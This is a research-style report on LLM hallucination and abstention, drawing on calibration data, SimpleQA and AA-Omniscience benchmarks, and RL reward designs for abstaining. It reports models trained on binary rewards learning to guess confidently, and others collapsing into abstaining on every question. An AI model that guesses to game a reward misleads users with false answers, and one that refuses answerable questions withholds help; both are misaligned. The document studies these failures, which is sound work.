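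When Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models the plain prompts they had used for the base models, 49% to 85% of the increase in confident errors disappeared. The rest remained, so post-training did change the models. But these figures suggest that the chat format contributed at least as much to the increase, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to changes in the models themselves.

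### Why calibration can worsen while abstention rises

Huang and colleagues also tested the smaller Tülu 3 checkpoints, so calibration and abstention can be compared in the same models. The second and third columns of the table are shares of all of Huang and colleagues' questions. The last column repeats the recall from AbstentionBench.

| Checkpoint, 8B | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers | Abstention recall |
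|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 44% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 43% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 53% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 51% |

A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than about 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. The base model met that standard, and each later stage moved the model further from it. DPO more than doubled the number of confident errors, yet it also increased abstention the most.

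The two results don't contradict each other, because training can teach a model to question a false premise without lowering its confidence in a birthday it made up. The questions also differ, as Huang and colleagues used answerable ones and abstention recall covers only unanswerable ones. Neither study measured how often the checkpoints abstained on answerable questions they couldn't answer correctly, so each stage's effect on that kind of abstention remains unknown.

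Calibration still matters for abstention because a developer can withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 95%, the final Tülu model would answer about 28% of the questions and the base model about 7%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three points, the final model scores higher, at 13.1 points per 100 questions against 5.7. If the penalty is nine points, the base model scores higher, at 4.0 against −9.9.

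Raising the cutoff can compensate for inflated confidence only if right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers separated right from wrong with a score of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, close to chance, in post-trained ones. The models' internal activity remained more informative. In Mistral 7B, a simple classifier applied to a late layer scored 0.809 before DPO and 0.804 after it. A developer with access to that activity could still catch many errors that repeated sampling would miss.

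## What benchmarks show about released models

The makers of the leading commercial models rarely publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so outsiders have to judge these models by testing the finished versions. Two tests of factual recall are useful here because they count abstentions separately from wrong answers. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience in 2025. On these tests, some new models guess more than the versions they replaced, while others guess much less.

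### How SimpleQA works

Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA from 4,326 short questions that people wrote to make GPT-4 answer incorrectly. They kept a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Wei and colleagues combine two percentages into a single F-score: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share of its attempts that are right. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. With accuracy C and error rate W in percent, it works out as

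F = 200C / (100 + C + W)

An extra guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 30 therefore gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right. The F-score is stricter than accuracy grading, which rewards every guess, but it is still lenient. Wei and colleagues also suggested subtracting an adjustable penalty for each wrong answer, and Jackson and colleagues used this idea in AA-Omniscience.

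### OpenAI's comparison of two small models

In 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, the small reasoning version of GPT-5. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |
| F-score | 30 | 24 |
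| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

The older model, o4-mini, abstained 51 percentage points less often than the newer one, but its accuracy was only 2 points higher and its error rate was 49 points higher. If the two models gave the same results on the questions both attempted, only about 4% of o4-mini's additional answers were correct. o4-mini scores higher overall only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 times the credit for a correct one.

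The newer model abstains far more than the older one, so in order of release this comparison shows abstention recovering, although people often cite it as an example of a model that learned to guess. OpenAI trained both models to reason with reinforcement learning, so the presence of that stage can't explain the gap. The two models may also know about the same amount, or the newer one may know more. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to guess, its abstention rate fell by about 60 points without any further training, which is more than the gap between these two models.

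### How AA-Omniscience works

An automated agent writes the questions for AA-Omniscience from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It revises or drops questions that are ambiguous or depend on the wording of one source, and tests the rest on models from many developers to make sure they are hard enough. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks which type of error JavaScript produces when a programmer applies its delete operator to "super.prop".

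Jackson and colleagues test models without web search or other tools. They instruct the models to answer only if they are confident, and add that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into four groups. For example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. Partially correct replies and abstentions add nothing to the net score. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct.

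A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of zero. At launch in 2025, that score would have ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Although the models were instructed to answer only when confident, one attempted 42% of the questions and all the others attempted at least 65%.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. General ability did not predict the ranking well. The older Llama 3.1 405B scored above Kimi K2 Thinking, which is newer and more capable. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

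OpenAI offers one reason a weaker model can be better at abstaining. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with limited ability has to estimate each time whether it can answer correctly.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash. Artificial Analysis listed the model's accuracy at 54%, so the 91% applies to the other 46% of questions. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 42% of all questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 4%. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition can't be right, because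 it would mean Gemini 3 Pro was right on 54% of the questions and wrong on 88% of them.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although the model makes no new errors.

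This quirk affects the Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking that combines nine tests into one score. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, which Artificial Analysis's methodology splits into 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. In the example, the newly learned answer adds 0.10 index points for accuracy and subtracts 0.11 for the higher hallucination rate.

For most models the weighting does discourage wild guesses. With accuracy c and hallucination rate h as fractions, answering instead of abstaining raises the index only if the chance of being right exceeds

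1 / (3 − 2c − h)

The threshold is never below one third. It is about 50% for a model with 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, and about 83% for a model with 65% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate. It therefore depends on the model's existing scores, but it should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic used AA-Omniscience in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published at release. Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

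On the benchmark's public questions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was 57 on the scale from −100 to 100, which was above every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher but within the margin of error.

Since the net score hardly changed, Mythos 5.1 gained about one correct answer and one wrong answer for every two abstentions it gave up. If its other answers didn't change, its marginal accuracy was about 50%, or somewhat lower if the small drop in the net score was real.

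How far marginal accuracy was below 50% depends on how far abstention fell. Suppose the net score dropped by 2 points. If abstention fell by 10 points, then accuracy rose by 4 points and marginal accuracy was 40%. If abstention fell by only 4 points, then accuracy rose by 1 point and marginal accuracy was 25%.

Either way, the additional attempts were much less reliable than the model's answers in general. A net score of 57 with no abstentions would mean 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, and any abstentions would make the share of correct attempts higher. At least 78% of Mythos 5.1's attempts were therefore correct, compared with roughly half of the additional ones. One would expect this gap if a model lowered its confidence threshold for answering.

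The steady net score is only weakly reassuring, because guesses that are right about half the time hardly change it. The same change in behavior helps a user who loses a quarter of a point per wrong answer and clearly hurts one who loses three points. In a broader automated audit, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 somewhat less prone to hallucination than its earlier models, but that judgment mostly concerned other failures, such as misreporting the contents of a file.

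### Successive releases on AA-Omniscience

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original.

Most models score lower on the new set, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, though the model was the same. Corrections to faulty questions may explain part of that drop, since a correct answer can be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

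The table shows percentages of all questions. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, except for GPT-5, where it is calculated from the hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. Rounding can shift a figure by about a percentage point.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
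| GPT-5 | v1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1 | 63 | 20 | 17 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 58 | 4 | 38 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | v1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

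Newer models do not necessarily guess more. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by 24 points, wrong answers fell by 29 points, and abstentions became slightly more common.

Google's models changed direction twice on abstention. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes its top ranking in late 2025 mainly to its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly (later leaderboards list Gemini 3 Pro at 56%, not 54%) but gave roughly half as many wrong answers. Nearly all the questions it stopped attempting were therefore ones that Gemini 3 Pro had answered incorrectly.

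Argon became even more cautious. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while its abstentions and partial answers rose by 19 points. About a quarter of the attempts it gave up would therefore have been correct. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the change would still raise its score.

Gemini 4 Carbon, released a month later, went back to attempting more questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that its accuracy was 10 points higher than Argon's and its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. Wrong answers rose from about 2% of all questions to between 4% and 5%. Abstention therefore fell by more than accuracy rose, but about four in five of the new attempts were correct if the other answers stayed the same. Carbon scores higher than Argon as long as the penalty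 for a wrong answer is less than about four points. At a penalty of nine points, Argon leads by 29 to 16.

A drop in abstentions is harmless when the model has learned the answers, as Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained or gave partial answers about 15 points less often than Opus 4.1, but its accuracy was 29 points higher and its error rate 14 points lower. The two models were tested on different questions, but most models scored lower on the newer set, so the real improvement is probably at least this large.

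Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, but the model gives wrong answers about 5 points more often than Claude Opus 5.5, and its net score is 2 points lower. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on an earlier release, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both accuracy and net score but only 15th on hallucination rate. The leaderboard figures predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026.

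Models with similar net scores can also behave very differently. On the old questions, Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43, but Astra's rate of correct answers was 13 percentage points higher and its rate of wrong answers 12 points higher. If each wrong answer lost three points, Argon would score 26 and Astra 3. Someone who can't check the answers should prefer Argon, though Astra might be better for someone who checks every one.

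### The reported 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a far lower rate for Carbon than the 11% above and dates it to a November 7 update of AA-Omniscience v1.1. But both the launch article and the leaderboard from Artificial Analysis give 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

Voss most likely attributed Argon's result to Carbon. The article calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis had described Argon in very similar terms in September, as having the lowest rate of any model that scored 45 or more on its Intelligence Index.

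Voss also writes that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, which confuses the hallucination rate with the error rate. This matters little here, because Carbon's error rate happens to be between 4% and 5%.

Artificial Analysis's own pages also contain mistakes. In March 2026, they listed Claude Opus 4.1 with a hallucination rate of 0%. That contradicts the launch paper, where the model's accuracy of 36% and net score of 4.8 together imply that it answered about 31% of all questions wrong.

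### Reasoning effort

Many models now have a setting, usually called effort, for how long they reason before answering. Higher effort helps with mathematics and programming, but it improves accuracy on factual recall only slightly, because a model can't work out an obscure birthday by thinking longer.

Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 went from 56% to 57% between its second-highest and highest settings, according to the same source's April 2026 figures. Opus 5.5 answered 66% correctly at its second-highest setting and about 65% at its highest, a difference that rounding could explain.

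With gains this small, even a slight drop in abstention would increase errors. A long chain of reasoning could cause such a drop by making a doubtful guess look better supported. It could also increase abstention by giving the model a chance to notice a contradiction and withdraw its answer.

The evidence doesn't settle which is more common. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on unanswerable science questions, OpenAI's o1 abstained most at medium effort and less at both low and high. Low effort doesn't ensure a low hallucination rate on factual recall. When AA-Omniscience launched, GPT-5 at its minimal setting had one of the ten highest accuracies but also a high hallucination rate. A useful comparison would report correct answers, errors and abstentions at each setting, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether errors have replaced abstentions.

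### Why releases can't isolate reinforcement learning

Two releases can differ in size, base model and training data as well as in reinforcement learning, and developers seldom give details. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Each of these differences can change abstention. A larger model remembers more facts, so it has fewer reasons to abstain even if its threshold for answering stays the same. It may also know a little about many more topics, which makes its remaining gaps harder to recognize, as in OpenAI's Māori example. More recent training data can also help, but it mattered little for the original AA-Omniscience questions because fewer than 2% depended on facts first published in 2025.

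A model may also abstain on AA-Omniscience because the prompt tells it to, yet still guess in ordinary use, as Wang and colleagues' model did without its instruction. An improvement on the benchmark could therefore come from better instruction-following without a change in the model's default behavior.

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback that lets its safeguards pass requests to an older model. In Anthropic's own test of this fallback, requests blocked over cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8, and those blocked over biology or AI research went to Opus 5. Some questions about health or software could trigger the same safeguards, so part of Fable's score may come from the older models' answers. Anthropic's factuality test avoided this problem by using the final version of Mythos 5.1 directly.

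The closest comparisons are between neighboring releases from one developer on the same questions. Mythos 5.1 is an update of Mythos 5, and Carbon came out a month after Argon at the same standard price. Both times, abstention fell by more points than accuracy rose. A binary reward could cause this, but so could a deliberate decision to make an over-cautious model more helpful. Google had good reason to make that change, since Argon left half the questions without a full answer and most of Carbon's additional answers were right.

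## Training with rewards that give credit for abstaining

If models stop abstaining because training scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, changing only the reward should prevent this. Several research groups have tested this with a ternary reward, which assigns different values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. In most of their experiments, the models kept abstaining and made far fewer errors. But some models learned to abstain on every question, and others never learned to abstain.

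The earlier group of eight rollouts had one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 respectively, the mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.696.

| Rollouts | Advantage of each, binary reward | Advantage of each, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| 3 abstentions | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| 4 wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 |

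Abstentions now become more likely. The combined advantage of the five attempts falls from +1.13 under the binary reward to −1.62 under the ternary one, so training no longer reinforces answering. The model also learns from questions it can't answer. In a group of three abstentions and five wrong answers, each abstention gets +1.29 and each wrong answer gets −0.77, whereas both got zero under the binary reward. Abstentions still become less likely when a group has more correct answers than wrong ones, because the mean reward is then above zero.

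### The same training with two rewards

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of each model got +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is equivalent under GRPO to a binary reward of 1 and 0. The other version got the ternary reward. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

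| Model and setting | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

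The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention, while the ternary reward increased it. The two versions differed only in their reward, which is strong evidence that the binary reward caused the drop in abstention.

The binary results also include accuracy before training, which most of the earlier experiments lack. Without documents, abstention fell by about 15 points in both models while accuracy rose by 5 or 6, so errors rose by 9 to 10 points. With documents, Llama's accuracy rose by 14.5 points and its abstention fell by only 8, so it made fewer errors. This may be because a model can learn to find answers in documents more easily than to recall facts.

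Gao and colleagues found a similar split when they trained the same two models with a binary reward on Natural Questions. Both models stopped abstaining completely. Qwen had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training, and its accuracy rose by only 14 points, so its errors rose by 18.5 points. Llama had abstained on only 6%, and its accuracy rose by 17.6 points, so its errors fell by 11.6 points. A binary reward can therefore remove all of a model's abstentions and still reduce its errors, if accuracy rises by more than the abstention rate falls.

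In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with the binary reward, but it also lowered the error rate by 29 to 58 percentage points. The trade is worthwhile in all four settings if a wrong answer is penalized by more than about 0.3 points.

Many of the new abstentions were on questions the model was unlikely to answer correctly. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the ternary version of Llama abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary version was wrong nearly every time. On questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, the ternary version's error rate also fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, although its abstention rate rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

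Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions, and its net score was highest at 0. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a much more abrupt change with the same method. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9 they abstained far more, and raising the reward to 0 made little further difference.

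GRPO's formula probably explains the jump. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards. An abstention worth −0.9 then gets the same advantage as one worth 0.

### Penalties of different sizes

Telling a model about the penalty, without retraining it, may do little to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports a test of 11 leading models of 2025, with prompts that set a score of 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On grade-school mathematics, their behavior hardly changed even at a penalty of 100, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to stated penalties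 on SimpleQA, where they are wrong much more often.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, rewards the model using the same scoring. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

| Penalty | Confidence threshold | Abstention after training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
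| 0 | 0% | Almost none | About 15% |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50%, 67% or 83% | About 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones | About 3% or less |
| 10 | 91% | About 40% of all puzzles | Under 1% |
| 20 | 95% | All puzzles | None |

Trained with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model got 77.5% of the puzzles right, abstained on 19.5%, and got at most 3% wrong. The copy trained without a penalty got about 85% right and 15% wrong. The penalty raised the net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, from about 70 to at least 74.5.

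The copy trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on about 90% of even the easy puzzles around step 80, but by step 300 it was answering most of them again.

At a penalty of 20, the model never recovered, although it would have scored higher by answering. The copy trained at a penalty of 5 got about 66% of the puzzles right and 0.6% wrong. Even with 20 points off for each wrong answer, it would have scored about 55 points per 100 puzzles, while the copy trained at 20 abstained on everything and scored zero. Since the model could have learned a better policy, its abstaining was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the penalty.

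Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered after training. When the researchers gave the penalty-1 model the same puzzle again after each abstention, for up to 64 attempts, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, with about 7% wrong. Retrying works for puzzles because a new chain of reasoning may succeed where the last one failed, but it should help much less with facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

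### A sweep of abstention rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

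| Abstention reward | Confidence threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite's behavior changed abruptly between abstention rewards of −0.25 and 0. Before training, 48% of its attempts were correct, so answering everything scored better than abstaining at a threshold of 37.5% and worse at 50%. About 71% of Qwen's attempts were correct, which was above the highest threshold, and it kept answering most questions. Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen's stability to better calibration in larger models, but its higher accuracy could explain much of the difference.

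Training didn't clearly help Qwen, whose net score was 38.1 before training and at best 37.7 afterwards. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

### When a model abstains on everything

When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every rollout then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. They call this failure the "abstention trap". Larger batches prevented total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

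They traced the trap to the mix of groups at the start. Most of the groups that affect abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and every such group makes abstention more likely. If willingness to answer is partly shared across questions, these groups also make the model less likely to answer questions it would have got right.

Che and colleagues derive when this happens. Their model collapses only if three conditions hold:

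- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- All questions share a common control over whether to answer, with a limited range, so the model can't adjust each question freely.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, as it does under a ternary reward.

Suppose the model answers with probability a. The reward changes the logit of a in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. The gradient of the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behavior, contains the same factor, so it shrinks along with the reward signal.

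Under the resulting collapse law, the average reward starts below zero and the gap to zero shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the gap. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement while the model stops answering.

GRPO changes the law in two ways. While a typical group still contains an answer, the loss shrinks faster, as 1/t². Once answers are rarer than that, the size of the penalty stops mattering, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one rollout in eight is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then learns a threshold of 50% even if the developer intended 90%. Reinforced Hesitation used a version of GRPO without this division, so its penalties kept their intended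 sizes.

In Che and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, a small Qwen model stopped answering questions it could still get right. By the end of that run, the reward signal was zero and the KL penalty had almost no effect. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, and it didn't start again for about 6,000 steps. Jha and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps, so their runs would have ended long before such a recovery.

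### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

Che and colleagues give two reasons why TruthRL avoided this outcome. It used a penalty of 1, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty had no effect. Its training questions may also have been easy enough, particularly with retrieved documents, that answering all of them didn't lose points.

Published results allow a rough check of the second reason. All the runs below used rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so answering everything loses points if fewer than half of the answers are correct. The figures come from test questions, which may be easier or harder than the training questions.

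| Study | Model and questions | Attempts correct before training | Accuracy before → after | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 23% → 12% | 83% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 31% → 25% | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 39% → 35% | 54% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 40% → 39% | 45% |
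| Jha and colleagues | Granite 2B, medical exams | 48% | 45% → 15% | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 49% → 57% | 24% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 49% → 50% | 32% |
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 71% | 65% → 56% | 16% |

Accuracy fell in every run where answering every question would have lost points, and the abstention rate ended at 45% or more. Some of that abstention is appropriate, since a model that can answer fewer questions correctly should abstain more. But the Qwen model on Natural Questions also lost half of its correct answers, and Granite lost two thirds.

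The explanation is incomplete, because none of these models ended up abstaining on every question, even in the five runs where answering lost points. The models could probably tell some hard questions from easy ones well enough to keep answering the easy ones. Che and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it predicts no collapse when each question has its own setting.

A model can also avoid ending up abstaining on every question if its answers improve quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics, where about 70% of its attempts were correct at the start, so answering everything lost points at first if the penalty for a wrong answer was above about 2.3. The model stopped answering in both runs with a penalty of about 9, but kept answering in the only run they tried with a penalty of about 3.

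They describe the outcome as a race between the penalty, which makes attempts rarer, and training on the remaining attempts, which makes them more accurate. If accuracy passes the threshold while the model still attempts enough questions, the model goes back to answering more often. The temporary silence in Reinforced Hesitation at a penalty of 10 fits this description.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training so that it can't erode faster than accuracy improves. Their model answers every question and estimates its confidence in each answer. The reward combines credit for a correct answer with a score for how closely the confidence matches the result. Only after training does the developer withhold answers below a confidence cutoff. With this method, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the cutoff rose from 47% to about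 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so their results don't show that a model can learn to state it in words.

### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Another approach keeps abstention in training but adjusts its reward to each question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate the difficulty of a question from the share of attempts in its group that are correct, p. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so they set its value at the difference:

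(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

An abstention is worth +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. In the group of eight, one of the five attempts is correct, so p is 0.2 and an abstention is worth 0.6.

Using this value directly as the reward raises the group's mean, which lowers the advantage of the correct answer from +1.98 to +1.34. This matters because correct answers to hard questions are rare, so the model has few chances to learn from them. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward, then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions.

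KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. If any rollout in the group is correct, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer and gives abstentions and wrong answers −1 each. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows all four rewards applied to two groups of eight rollouts.

| Rollouts | Binary | Fixed ternary | TIAR | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
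| **One correct answer in the group** | | | | |
| 1 correct | +2.65 | +1.98 | +1.98 | +2.65 |
| 3 abstentions | −0.38 | +0.54 | +1.14 | −0.38 |
| 4 wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| **No correct answer in the group** | | | | |
| 3 abstentions | 0 | +1.29 | +2.29 | +1.29 |
| 5 wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

KARL thus acts like a binary reward when the group contains a correct answer and like a fixed ternary reward when it doesn't. This weakens the incentive to abstain rather than guess. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and in those groups an abstention would earn no more than an error.

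TIAR has the opposite effect on hard questions, where it rewards abstention more than the fixed reward does. But the threshold for abstaining is still 50%. An attempt with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so abstaining earns more exactly when p is below 50%.

The evidence for TIAR is weak. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps and tested them on AbstentionBench. In the detailed comparison, which used Llama, TIAR beat the fixed ternary reward on only 17 of 31 question sets, on a score combining how well the model catches unanswerable questions and avoids needless abstention. Each result comes from a single run. Average accuracy was practically the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%.

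KARL also splits training into two stages to avoid the abstention trap. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward, which gives no signal when a group contains only errors and abstentions. The other half use KARL's reward, so the model keeps its ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
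|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The two stages together gave 6.7 points more accuracy and 2.7 points more errors than using KARL's reward from the start. KARL scores higher than the fixed ternary reward only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points for Llama or about 0.75 points for Qwen. The threshold is lower for Qwen because KARL gave 24.2% wrong answers, compared with 5.1% for the fixed reward. KARL does better on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score for both models.

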